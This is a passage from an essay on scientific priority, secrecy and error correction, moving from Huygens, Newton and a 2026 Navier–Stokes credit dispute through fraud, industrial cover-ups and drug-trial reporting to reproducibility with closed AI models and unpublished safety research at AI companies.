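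In January 1675, for example, Huygens sent Oldenburg an anagram describing a watch regulated by a spiral spring. Oldenburg replied that their friends were eager to see it work, and on 20 February Huygens sent a description that Oldenburg could publish. Hooke, who believed he had invented such a watch years earlier, suspected Oldenburg of passing his ideas to Huygens. Huygens also offered Oldenburg and the Royal Society the English patent, so Oldenburg, who dated other people's claims as editor, stood to profit from one of them.

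### Newton judges his own case

Isaac Newton developed the calculus in the mid-1660s and showed it to very few people. In October 1676 he wrote a letter to the German philosopher and mathematician Gottfried Leibniz and put its central claim in a cipher. The unscrambled Latin states that Newton could get from an equation between changing quantities to their rates of change, and back again, but it doesn't explain how.

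Leibniz worked out his own version of calculus in 1675 and published it in 1684. Newton did not publish a full account of his until 1704. In 1711 Leibniz complained to the Royal Society that one of its fellows, John Keill, had accused him of taking Newton's method. Newton had been the Society's president since 1703. In 1712 a Society committee declared Newton the first inventor after about seven weeks, without asking Leibniz for his side. Newton drafted the committee's report himself, and later published an anonymous, favourable review of the verdict in the *Philosophical Transactions*.

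Newton was right about the date, but historians accept that Leibniz found the calculus independently. Leibniz had seen one of Newton's manuscripts in London in 1676, but his surviving notes on it deal with infinite series rather than the calculus. The cipher could not settle whether Leibniz had learned the calculus from Newton, because it recorded only what Newton knew in 1676.

### Navier–Stokes, September 2026

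A quarrel over influence broke out again in 2026. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of the seven Millennium Prize problems. One is whether a flow that follows these equations and starts smoothly can reach infinite speed in finite time, called blowup. The official wording allows solutions in which a smooth outside force pushes the fluid.

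Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic, had been working on this forced version. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reports Buckmaster's account. On 15 August they obtained forced blowup for the simpler Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. They had been putting their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. On 6 September Buckmaster met OpenAI staff about the company's own proof and learned that it also used a force. He called this "a bright red flag", because almost nobody else he knew of was taking that route. He asked whether the model had been trained on their Codex sessions and got no answer. He says that Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics research, twice pushed to remove Alpöge as an author, and that when he threatened to go public he was told, "Why would you ruin your career?" Buckmaster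 added that he did not know whether OpenAI had used their data and was not accusing anyone. According to Scientific American, he posted the results and his account at 11:58 p.m. on the Monday, the night before OpenAI's announcement.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives a different account. On 1 September the company's researchers heard a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved, and set a new internal model to work on all the open ones. They gave different groups of AI agents all four versions of the Navier–Stokes problem, two of which allow a force. The agents first solved an unforced Euler problem, which persuaded the company to concentrate on Navier–Stokes. About 10,000 agents found the proof roughly 88 hours after the effort began. OpenAI said it then offered a joint release and recognised the pair's priority on forced Euler. It also said neither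 its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before the pair released it. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory".

The forced route is weak evidence of copying. Quanta Magazine reports that both teams relied heavily on a strategy by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The European Mathematical Society (2026) traces OpenAI's proof to closely related work by those two and Fan Zheng, which OpenAI's paper cites. The agents could read a stored copy of the internet, so they did not need private drafts to find this approach.

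The question about training is harder to settle. OpenAI at first said it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (Awan, 2026) reports that OpenAI later said Buckmaster's prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the system. On Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) asked about the work before those two months, and how the company could now be so certain. These are reasonable questions, though the August breakthrough falls well inside the period that OpenAI ruled out. There is no public evidence that the model learned from the drafts, and outsiders have no way to check.

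Both sides agree that the rumour mattered. It was wrong, since Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved Euler, not Navier–Stokes. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said, "We were curious if ours could do it too." Believing that a problem had been solved was enough to start a search that cost millions of dollars, according to Mills (2026), in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*. The mathematician Terence Tao warned that researchers may now stop sharing promising directions at all. A public anagram or hash would offer little protection, because it also reveals that someone has a result. In 1610 Kepler responded to an anagram by trying to unscramble it, but a company can now respond by assigning thousands of agents to the underlying problem.

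### Is an AI company the new registrar?

Like Oldenburg, a company whose tools researchers use receives unpublished work and may have an interest in the same discovery. Its position is also stronger than his. Huygens could send Oldenburg a discovery as an anagram, but a researcher who wants Codex's help with a proof has to give it the proof in readable form. The company may also be able to put the equivalent of 10,000 mathematicians to work on what it receives, which Oldenburg could not do.

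But researchers went to Oldenburg to establish a date, and nobody uses Codex for that. An editor also had to read an idea to steal it, whereas a company can train a model on a customer's drafts without any employee reading them. The rules on training therefore matter more than anyone's discretion. Mills reports that OpenAI does not train on business customers' material by default, and that people with personal accounts can opt out. Live Science could not determine which kind of account Buckmaster had.

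OpenAI also holds the records that would help settle a dispute about its own conduct, which is uncomfortably close to Newton's position in 1712. Its denial may well be true, but the independent investigation Buckmaster has asked for would be more useful than further assurances from either side.

### What a checked proof leaves open

None of this casts doubt on the theorem. OpenAI released its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check that every step follows logically from the stated definitions. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, but after that they don't have to trust the author to know the proof is correct. This is a great improvement on an anagram, because even a hostile rival can check the result.

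Mathematicians can sometimes get this certainty without Lean. In July 2026 Alpöge announced on Twitter that Anthropic's Claude had helped him find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous open problem in algebra. The post included the date, the claim and the means of testing it, and mathematicians confirmed the counterexample within a day (Hammersley, 2026, *Frontier models, transparency and trust*).

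A Lean file, however, contains only the steps of an argument. It cannot show who first thought of the strategy or what the model had learned from. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (2026), from the unsigned newsletter Popular AI, makes this point and adds that outsiders can hardly audit where a closed model gets its ideas. People also may not learn much from a correct proof. Brumfiel (2026), in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, reports that mathematicians say they are not learning much from this one.

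## Does open publication correct errors faster?

A computer can't check most scientific claims the way it can check a Lean proof, so an error remains until a person notices it. Publishing a claim puts it in front of more people who might notice the error.

Suppose each of n readers independently has a probability p of finding a particular flaw. Each reader misses it with probability 1 − p, and all of them miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one reader finds it is therefore:

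1 − (1 − p)^n

If each reader independently has a 2% chance of catching the flaw, ten readers inside a company have about an 18% chance of catching it between them, while two hundred outside readers have about a 98% chance. Publication should also help people find the flaw sooner. Finding it takes fifty readers on average, which means five years if ten people a year study the work and five months if ten people a month do.

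This assumes that all two hundred readers check the work. If only one in ten does, the chance that someone finds the flaw falls from 98% to 33%. It also assumes that readers have the necessary data and that their chances are independent. Suppose instead that there is a 50% chance that the flaw shows up only in unpublished data. If it is visible in the paper, each reader has a 4% chance of spotting it, and otherwise nobody can spot it. The average reader's chance is still 2%, and ten readers together have a 17% chance, almost the same as before. But two hundred readers now have only a 50% chance, and adding more readers would not raise it.

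The formula also stops at discovery. Somebody still has to report the flaw, and other people have to act on the report.

### Cold fusion, Schön and Theranos

| Case | What outsiders could see | Time from first public claim to exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Cold fusion | A press conference, then a short paper with few details | Under six weeks |
| Jan Hendrik Schön | Full papers with graphs, but no raw data | About two years |
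| Theranos | Results sold to customers, but almost no papers | About two years after its first pharmacy tests |

On 23 March 1989 two chemists, Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons, announced at the University of Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature. Their paper left out much of what others needed to repeat the experiment, and a group at MIT had to study one key measurement from television footage. But the claim was sensational and the apparatus was fairly cheap, so laboratories around the world tried to repeat it. Georgia Tech announced that it had detected neutrons, then withdrew the claim within days because its detector reacted to heat. On 1 May a team from Caltech told a physics meeting in Baltimore that it had found no fusion, and explained how poor stirring could have misled Fleischmann and Pons about the heat. Most physicists were by then convinced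 that the Utah claim was wrong, though a few researchers kept trying for decades.

Schön disclosed more, yet his errors lasted much longer. From 2000, while working at Bell Labs, the research arm of Lucent Technologies, he published a series of striking results on superconductors and tiny transistors. Other laboratories failed to repeat them, but the samples were hard to make, so it was easy to blame those laboratories' technique. There were also few qualified critics. According to Salon (2002), very few people can understand what experimental physicists do, let alone judge it.

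In 2002 physicists noticed, without needing a sample or a laboratory, similarities between graphs in two *Science* papers and one *Nature* paper by Schön, a physicist at Bell Labs (Durrani, 2002, *Bell Labs physicist fired for misconduct*). Bell Labs managers had known about problems with his work since the previous autumn but had put them down to sloppiness and poor record-keeping, according to Physics Today's *Investigation finds that one Lucent physicist engaged in scientific misconduct*. The company appointed a committee in late May. *Report of the Investigation Committee on the Possibility of Scientific Misconduct* (Beasley, Datta and colleagues, 2002) explains that even listing the accusations was complicated, partly because some people had made theirs in public. The committee found misconduct in 16 of 24 cases, and Bell Labs fired Schön in September.

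Weiss notes that Schön had not kept the records scientists are expected to keep. This made his published figures unusually valuable as evidence. If he had published only his conclusions, there would have been no graphs to compare. The committee cleared all his co-authors of misconduct, which suggests that the people closest to the work had missed the fraud too.

Theranos, founded by Elizabeth Holmes in 2003, claimed that it could run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood, but it treated its technology as a trade secret. In February 2015 the Stanford researcher John Ioannidis complained in the medical journal *JAMA* that the company had bypassed the scientific literature in making its claims. That October John Carreyrou of the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Theranos ran most of its tests on conventional machines and that some employees doubted the accuracy of its own device.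 He relied heavily on former employees, who took considerable legal risks by talking to him. In 2016 the company voided two years of results from the device.

Outsiders could test the product without knowing how it worked. Brian Kidd and colleagues did so in 2015 by sending 60 healthy adults to Theranos and two ordinary testing companies. Theranos reported abnormal results 1.6 times as often as the other two. The study came out in March 2016, after the newspaper investigation, although anyone could have run one like it in 2013.

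Schön's fraud and Theranos's lasted about equally long, so the dates alone are poor evidence that publication speeds correction. But a careful reader could catch Schön from his published papers, whereas Theranos fell because insiders talked to a journalist. Schön mostly wasted other physicists' time, while Theranos gave patients unreliable test results they might have acted on. The cold fusion claim collapsed quickest, even though Pons and Fleischmann disclosed little, because hundreds of capable people badly wanted to know whether it was true.

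### What happens when access is restricted

Larger studies don't rely on a few notorious cases, but two of the best measure how secrecy and legal restrictions affect later research, not how long errors last.

During the Second World War the US Patent Office ordered more than 11,000 patent applications into secrecy. Inventors who disclosed their work risked up to two years in prison. The government lifted nearly all the remaining orders at once in November 1945, so an invention filed in 1940 could have spent five years in secret, and one filed in mid-1945 only a few months. Gross (2022) used these differences in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, comparing secret patents with others from the same year and technical class and checking whether later patents cited them.

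Among firms without government research contracts, patents kept secret longer were less likely to ever be cited. Relative to comparable open patents, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a citation than those filed in 1940, which stayed secret longer. Government contractors showed no such effect, perhaps because they could ask permission to share inventions with suppliers. The loss of citations appeared mainly among patents filed three or four years later and then faded, so inventors seem to have skipped a generation of improvements but eventually picked up the ideas again.

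The secrecy orders also kept technology from the public, as intended. New technical words from the titles of secret patents became noticeably more common in books only from 1945, when the government lifted the orders. The same policy slowed the people who might have built on that technology.

*Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams, 2010) studied a milder restriction. The private company Celera raced the public Human Genome Project to sequence human DNA. From 2001 to 2003, Celera held contractual rights over 1,682 genes that the public project had not yet sequenced. Anyone could view the data, and academics could use it for non-commercial research, but companies needed a licence to develop products. By 2009, scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers on each Celera gene, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in the same year.

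Part of that gap arose because the public project had sequenced genes of known medical value first. Williams therefore also compared Celera's genes with one another. The public project re-sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and 635 in 2003, apparently without choosing the more promising ones first. Scientists' knowledge of the second group stayed about a year behind. Overall, Williams estimates that Celera's rights reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30%. Celera's entry may still have been good for science, because the public project then moved its target date from 2005 to 2003.

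Gross's and Williams's results bear on n in the formula, since fewer people working on an invention or a gene presumably means fewer who might notice a fault in it. That inference is reasonable, but neither study counted mistakes, so the 20 to 30% is not the rate at which secrecy preserves errors. Celera's data wasn't secret, so its case is about licences, which can discourage work on something that everyone can see.

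### The cost of racing to publish

*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) comes closer to measuring error. Hill and Stein studied the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of three-dimensional structures of proteins and other large molecules. Each entry has objective quality measures, such as the finest detail the experiment could resolve. They predicted each structure's scientific potential from what researchers knew before they started, then compared structures at the 90th percentile of predicted potential with those at the 10th.

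Teams were 60% more likely to race each other to finish promising structures than less promising ones. They finished the promising structures more than two months sooner, but the quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

Two results together make a good case that racing itself lowers quality, rather than important proteins simply being harder to work on. Hill and Stein looked at publicly funded groups whose job was to deposit a wide variety of structures and who cared less about being first. Among these groups, the link between a protein's potential and poor quality was weaker. In a separate survey experiment, researchers expected to work faster and run fewer checks when told that a project was competitive.

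Scientists race for priority, the reward that Merton credited with pushing them to publish at all. An incentive that gets results published sooner can therefore also make them worse. This makes the three years that Huygens spent checking his theory of Saturn's ring somewhat easier to justify.

Once the structures were public, though, other scientists could see which ones were poor and redo them. Later deposits recovered most of the lost quality. These corrections were expensive because improving a structure usually requires a new experiment, which costs about $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate the total cost since 1971 at between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion, though the range is wider under other assumptions about the price of an experiment.

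### Published, and still wrong

Doubtful findings in psychology can survive for years after publication. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a group of about 270 researchers, reported in *Science* on its attempts to repeat 100 studies that three psychology journals had published in 2008. Results were statistically significant in 97% of the original studies but only 36% of the repeats, and the effects in the repeats were about half as large on average.

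A failed replication doesn't prove the original wrong, since the participants or the procedure may have differed, but a drop this large is hard to explain by such differences alone. The papers had been available for about seven years, but most readers had no practical way to tell which findings would hold up. They often lacked the raw data and could not see failed experiments that other laboratories had never published.

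Other researchers also had little reason to look for errors, because the priority system rewards making a claim much more than checking one. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) describes replications as slow, hard to publish and professionally risky, because colleagues don't regard them as original research.

Finding an error may not be enough to correct it either. Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy (2021) followed papers from several large replication projects and found that those that failed to replicate had attracted more citations than those that held up. After the failures became public, only 12% of new citations to the failed papers mentioned the failed replication.

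AI could make it routine to check papers for errors. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) found that language models could reproduce a substantial share of published findings, with similar results for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight GLM-5.1. Some runs produced nothing usable, so such a check is a first screening rather than a verdict. Still, a journal could run it on every paper it receives, which no journal could afford to do with human experts.

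Copies of one model are likely to share the same blind spots, however, so a thousand of them are not equivalent to a thousand independent readers. Reanalysing a study's own data also can't show whether the result would hold for new participants, and it may miss carefully forged data. The models still need the data, so automation makes disclosure more useful but doesn't replace it.

### When the model under study changes or disappears

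Researchers studying a closed AI model face a problem that psychologists don't, because the company that owns the model can change or withdraw it.

Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, searched the abstracts of biomedical papers published since 2022 for the names of the models they used. Of 8,931 mentions, 77.7% were of closed commercial models. About 42% were of a model that the company had already retired or was due to retire within two years of the paper's publication. Anthropic retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2025, and a third of the papers that mention it were published after that. Wolfrath and colleagues acknowledge that they used OpenAI's GPT-4o to extract the names, so their own study has the same reproducibility risk.

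When a company retires a model, findings that depend on it don't become false, but the chance of catching errors that show up only when someone reruns the experiment falls to roughly zero.

Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, tried to rerun published experiments that used commercial LLMs. They started with 85 papers from two leading software engineering conferences in 2024. Eighteen used OpenAI models and appeared to come with complete code and data. Only five of these had working materials, and of those five, two could be partly reproduced and none fully.

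In one of the five, the original paper reported that GPT-4 correctly translated 79.9% of a set of Python programs into other languages. Fifteen new runs gave figures between roughly 46% and 55%. The original paper had not recorded the exact version of GPT-4, so nobody can say whether its figure was wrong or the model had changed. Physicists who failed to repeat Schön's work could at least rule out the second kind of explanation, because the laws of nature had not changed between experiments.

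AI companies were only partly to blame. Retired models caused problems in five of the 18 papers, while missing files and incompatible software versions each affected six. Thirty-five of the full 85 papers provided no code or data. Conference badges for reusable materials didn't help much, since about half of the papers with one fell short of its requirements a year later. Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Software Engineering*, similarly found across 640 papers that badges often show that materials exist without guaranteeing that they work.

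Recording the version may not be enough. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports running an experiment on the same dated version of GPT-4o in May and June 2026. All eight runs in May showed a strong effect, and all eight in June showed exactly none. The paper concludes that the only plausible explanation is a silent update, although OpenAI says it does not change dated versions in ways that affect their output. That conclusion seems too confident, because eight results of exactly zero could also come from a fault in the testing software. But if OpenAI did change something, outsiders have no way to confirm it.

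Researchers may also be unable to tell which part of a commercial chatbot changed. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) point out that these chatbots can include hidden instructions, filters and search tools as well as a model. A change in any of these could alter the results.

Open weights help with replication because a researcher can keep an exact copy of the model. In *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026) discuss an earlier experiment that repeated the same text-labelling tasks over several months. Closed models varied more from run to run than human workers did, but an open-weight Llama model on the researchers' own machine varied less than the humans. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera add that the human figures came from a single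 pool of workers, so people in general may be less consistent than the comparison suggests. They recommend running a model many times and checking whether a replication gives the same spread of results, rather than requiring identical answers.

Even when a model is released openly, someone has to save a copy if others are to check results obtained with it. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) tested eight open models through a commercial hosting service, which withdrew four of them within ten weeks. Other researchers could in principle run the same models elsewhere, but the largest has 675 billion parameters and needs far more hardware than most academics have.

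Some claims don't depend on keeping the model. Michaelov and colleagues argue that a closed model is good enough to show that something is possible, or to produce an answer that people can check separately. For example, people could check OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof just as easily if the company deleted the model that found it. It is harder to verify how much the AI contributed to such a discovery. *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026) notes that companies and scientists who announce discoveries by AI generally don't publish the transcripts, which would show how much the humans contributed.

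To check a claim about how a model behaves, such as how often it refuses dangerous requests, researchers need access to the model itself. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that companies let researchers choose an exact version, keep old versions available for a reasonable period, and give credible assurances that these versions have not changed. They know of no company that does all this. It would cost money, but it would not require a company to reveal its weights or training methods.

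## What did corporate laboratories share, and what did they hide?

Companies sometimes gain by letting outsiders use their discoveries, as the American telephone monopoly AT&T did with the transistor. Physicists at Bell Labs, its research arm, built the first working transistor in December 1947. Transistors switch and amplify electric current, and were smaller, more efficient and more reliable than the vacuum tubes they replaced. AT&T kept the invention secret for about six months while it prepared patent applications, then announced it in the summer of 1948.

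In 1952 AT&T began licensing its transistor patents on standard terms, for a $25,000 advance against future royalties. It also taught people how to make transistors, since patents often leave out the practical details. The Computer History Museum's *1952: Bell Labs Licenses Transistor Technology* describes a nine-day course that April for over 100 people from 40 companies, including a visit to AT&T's transistor factory. Engineers nicknamed the published course material "Ma Bell's Cookbook".

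*Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2021) measured the effect by comparing 72 of Bell's patents with other companies' patents from the same year and technical field that had been cited equally often before 1952. After 1952, other companies' citations of Bell's patents rose by about 135% relative to the comparison group. Companies that had sent people to Bell's courses increased their citations most sharply, but about two-thirds of the extra citations came from companies that had not sent anyone.

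The transistor was such an unusual invention that no other patent is a close match for it, and some of the later inventions might only have come sooner. The two main patents had also been public since 1950 and 1951. Other companies got permission and training in 1952, not first access to the patents, so the 135% figure is weak evidence of the effect of ending secrecy.

In 1956 AT&T settled a government lawsuit that had accused it of monopolising telephone equipment. It had to license all 7,820 of its existing patents free of charge and stay out of every industry except telecommunications. *How antitrust enforcement can spur innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) found that citations of these patents by other companies rose by 17% over the next five years, mostly because of small, young companies and independent inventors. Almost none of the increase was in telecommunications,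 where rivals could use the patents but had no way to sell telephones, because AT&T's local telephone companies still refused to connect telephones made by anyone else.

### Why AT&T could afford to share

AT&T could fund Bell Labs with a small share of what Americans spent on long-distance calls, as Riordan (2010) explains in *Resuscitating industrial research without monopoly money*. Regulation made this income secure, so managers could support research that might not produce a return for decades. After the government broke up AT&T in 1984, the company had to compete for customers, and research without a quick return became much harder to justify.

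Sharing the transistor also did little harm to AT&T's business. A company that used it to build a pocket radio took no telephone customers away. Jack Morton, who led transistor development at Bell Labs, expected AT&T to benefit from other companies' improvements. The lawsuit, which began in 1949, gave managers another reason to keep licence fees low, because high fees would have drawn attention to AT&T's market power.

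AT&T was less generous with an invention that threatened its main business. In the 1930s Clarence Hickman, an engineer at Bell Labs, built a telephone answering machine that recorded messages on magnetic tape. AT&T kept the machine off the market because it feared that people would make fewer calls if their calls could be recorded.

When Google published the Transformer in 2017, its position was somewhat like AT&T's in 1952. Advertising paid for its research, and hardly anyone was selling products built on large language models. Frontier developers now compete to sell the technology their researchers study, so Bell's policy would cost them far more than it cost Bell.

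### Leaded petrol

General Motors researchers discovered in 1921 that adding tetraethyl lead to petrol stopped engines from knocking and allowed more powerful designs. Lead was already a well-known poison. In December 1922 the US Surgeon General asked whether anyone had considered the risk to public health. Thomas Midgley, who led the research, replied that the question had received serious consideration, "although no actual experimental data has been taken". Leaded petrol went on sale less than two months later.

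General Motors then paid the US Bureau of Mines to study exhaust fumes. Rosner and Markowitz (1985) used unpublished letters and contracts in *A 'Gift of God'?* to show how the company tightened its control over publication. The Bureau first agreed not to give newspapers progress reports. In June 1924 it agreed to submit its manuscripts for comment, and two months later it gave Ethyl, the company set up to sell the lead additive, the right to approve them. Bureau staff avoided the word "lead" in their own letters, in case any leaked.

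In October 1924 five workers died and 35 fell seriously ill at a Standard Oil laboratory in New Jersey that made tetraethyl lead, the petrol additive. The state's labour commissioner had never heard that the workers were in danger. The day after the fifth death, the US Bureau of Mines published preliminary findings that cleared leaded petrol. The *New York Times* later found more than 300 cases of lead poisoning at a DuPont plant in the same state. Local editors said the company suppressed such news.

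Ethyl suspended sales in 1925, and the Surgeon General appointed a committee of scientists. After seven months the committee found no good grounds for a ban, but it warned that wider use might cause slower, less obvious harm and urged the government to keep studying the problem. The government did not, and for about four decades Ethyl and other companies paid for most of the research, much of it led by Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical director.

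Some of what the companies knew came out through an unrelated antitrust case that the government brought against DuPont. The case papers included a confidential history of the business that DuPont wrote in 1936. Kovarik (2005), in *ETHYL*, cites DuPont's admission in that history that the companies knew how dangerous the additive was before the 1924 deaths. A month before the deaths, visiting DuPont engineers had found Standard Oil's precautions "grossly inadequate". Kovarik also found internal memos about other ways to prevent knocking, including alcohol, although executives had told the public that no substitute existed.

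The companies hid workers' illnesses and misled people about alternatives to leaded gasoline, but they did not have a secret study proving that exhaust fumes harmed the public. The longer-lasting failure was that hardly any independent researchers were studying the danger. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson, who had been trying to measure the age of the Earth, reported that people were absorbing far more lead than was natural. The government limited lead in gasoline in the 1970s, partly because it ruined the catalytic converters that carmakers were adding to reduce other pollution. A 1985 government study, cited by Type Investigations (2000), estimated that lead-related heart disease had killed up to 5,000 Americans a year before the phase-out.

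### Cigarettes and fluorinated chemicals

In February 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at the cigarette company R.J. Reynolds, reviewed the published research for his employer and concluded that it tended to support a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. Eleven months later Reynolds and other companies said in more than 400 newspapers that they believed their products were not injurious to health. They also promised to fund research, and over the following decades their grants supported thousands of scientific papers.

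Addison Yeaman, the chief lawyer at Brown & Williamson, wrote in a July 1963 memo, "We are, then, in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". In April 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies, including Brown & Williamson, testified to Congress that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Yeaman's memo became public the next month. Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm working for the company, had secretly copied thousands of pages of its documents, and a set reached Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco. Lawsuits by American states later forced the companies to release millions more pages.

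Teague had relied on published studies, so smokers could in principle have learned about the cancer risk without him. But they could not learn that people inside the companies agreed with the critics. DuPont and 3M could hide more, because few people outside the industry had heard of the chemicals the two companies were using.

DuPont bought a fluorinated chemical called PFOA from 3M and used it to make Teflon in West Virginia. In 1961 DuPont's researchers found that PFOA enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. In 1981 3M told DuPont that the chemical appeared to cause eye defects in unborn rats. DuPont then checked seven babies born to women in its Teflon division and found that two had eye defects. By 1984 it had also found PFOA in local tap water, but it did not tell the residents for more than 15 years.

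In 1999 a cattle farmer named Wilbur Tennant sued DuPont after many of his cows died. His lawyer, Rob Bilott, found the studies among about 110,000 pages that DuPont had to hand over, and in 2001 he sent the evidence to the US Environmental Protection Agency. A separate settlement with residents paid for an independent study of about 69,000 people. The study found probable links between PFOA and six conditions, including kidney and testicular cancer.

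3M had an earlier warning about a related chemical, PFOS. In 1975 two university scientists told the company that they had found a fluorine compound in ordinary blood-bank samples and suspected it came from 3M's products. 3M's laboratory soon matched the compound to PFOS, which 3M made, but the company did not tell the government that PFOS was in the general public's blood until 1998. Many of 3M's internal documents became public in 2018, when Minnesota settled a lawsuit against the company.

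These histories come largely from court cases, so they overrepresent failures. A company that found a danger and quietly abandoned the product would probably never have been sued. Lawyers also look for the most damaging documents rather than typical ones.

### Drug trials, where someone kept a full list

Drug trials largely avoid this problem. A company that wants to sell a medicine in the United States must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial it plans to use in its application, say in advance how it will measure success, and later submit the results. Researchers can therefore compare what the FDA saw with what doctors could read.

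Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) did this in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, which examined 74 trials of 12 antidepressants that the FDA approved between 1987 and 2004. For the eight older drugs, they used FDA reviews that colleagues had obtained through freedom-of-information requests. They then searched the medical literature for every trial and wrote to the companies about those they couldn't find. In the table below, "questionable" trials are those that failed on their main measure but succeeded on several others, or that failed for technical reasons.

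| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published in line with the FDA's judgement | Published as positive anyway | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

Journal articles reported positive results for 94% of the published trials, whereas the FDA considered 51% of all the trials positive. The articles also made the drugs look 32% more effective on average than the full data did. The drugs still worked better than a placebo, but patients and doctors had an exaggerated idea of how much better.

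In 11 articles, the writers presented a more favourable outcome as the main result because the one chosen in advance had shown no significant benefit. In nine of those articles, they left out the original outcome altogether.

Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had withheld the missing trials or journals had rejected them. In at least one case, a leaked document shows the company's motive. In 1998, the maker of the antidepressant paroxetine advised that it would be commercially unacceptable to state that the drug had not been shown to work in adolescents.

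The antidepressant data also suggest that the number of published papers is a poor guide to candour. The companies had published 51 of the 74 trials, but nearly all the missing ones were unfavourable. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* breaks the same data down by drug. The share of unpublished trials ranged from none for fluoxetine (Prozac) to 67% for bupropion. Yet even fluoxetine looked about 10% more effective in journals than in the FDA's data. Publishing every trial did not guarantee an accurate picture, because the writers still chose which results to emphasise.

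### Did compulsory disclosure work?

In 2004 New York's attorney general sued GlaxoSmithKline, which by then owned paroxetine, for hiding unfavourable trials. The company settled and agreed to post summaries of its trial results online. That September a group of leading medical journals announced that it would publish new trials only if researchers had registered them in a public database before enrolling patients. A 2007 federal law then required sponsors of many trials to post their results there too, usually within a year of collecting the main data, or face fines of up to $10,000 a day.

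Registration lets readers see that a trial exists and what it was meant to measure, so a missing or altered result is easier to spot. But the requirement to post results proved harder to enforce. Nicholas DeVito and colleagues (2020) checked 4,209 trials whose results were due and found that 41% had reported on time and 64% had reported at all. Drug companies did better than universities. The FDA had not fined anyone for failing to report on time.

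Turner, Cipriani and colleagues repeated the comparison for four newer antidepressants in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy: Updated comparisons* (2022). The FDA had judged 15 of the drugs' 30 trials unsuccessful. Journals reported seven of those 15 accurately, compared with three of 36 in the original study, and exaggerated the drugs' benefit about half as much. The new rules probably explain some of the improvement, although journals and drug companies were also under more public scrutiny by then. Even so, eight of the 15 unsuccessful trials were missing from the journals or presented as successes.

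Compulsory reporting to a regulator is weaker if the regulator doesn't know what to ask for. Since 1977, American companies have had to tell the Environmental Protection Agency promptly about evidence that a chemical poses a substantial risk. DuPont's 1981 findings about babies came under that law, but the agency learned of them only because of Tennant's lawsuit. DuPont paid $16.5 million in 2005 to settle the agency's claims. The FDA is better placed because a company can't sell a new drug without first showing it the data.

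### Safety research inside AI companies

No public register lists the safety studies that AI companies have begun, so outsiders have to rely on what employees say. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 post on an online forum for AI researchers, collects accounts from current and former staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

Calvin French-Owen, who had recently left OpenAI, wrote that most of its safety work "isn't published". Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that OpenAI published most of its research on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival). Both may be right, because French-Owen was describing a large amount of practical work on problems such as abuse and self-harm, which may produce better filters rather than papers. But Steven Adler, another former employee, said that colleagues had resisted publishing work that drew attention to existential risk, and Gao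 acknowledged that others might not feel as free as he did.

Former Google DeepMind researchers told the Financial Times that the company had become wary of papers that might make its Gemini models look less capable or less safe than rivals' models. Two senior Anthropic researchers said staff were fairly free to publish but didn't publish everything. One described a policy of publishing safety research even when it hurt the company commercially.

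The post suggests several self-interested reasons for secrecy. A company may want a reputation as the only safe developer, or an advantage over its rivals when regulation tightens. If it finds an effective safeguard but considers it too expensive, publishing the finding would lead people to ask why the company isn't using the safeguard. Managers may also dislike papers that describe a problem without a solution. A former OpenAI policy researcher said such papers were much harder to get approved.

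Other reasons for not publishing are more innocent, and the post's author thinks they may explain most unpublished work. Good papers take time, and many improvements seem too small to write up. Some safety research would help rivals build more capable models, and a detailed account of how to defeat a model's safeguards could help criminals. Some researchers also worry that future models will learn bad behaviour from published descriptions of it.

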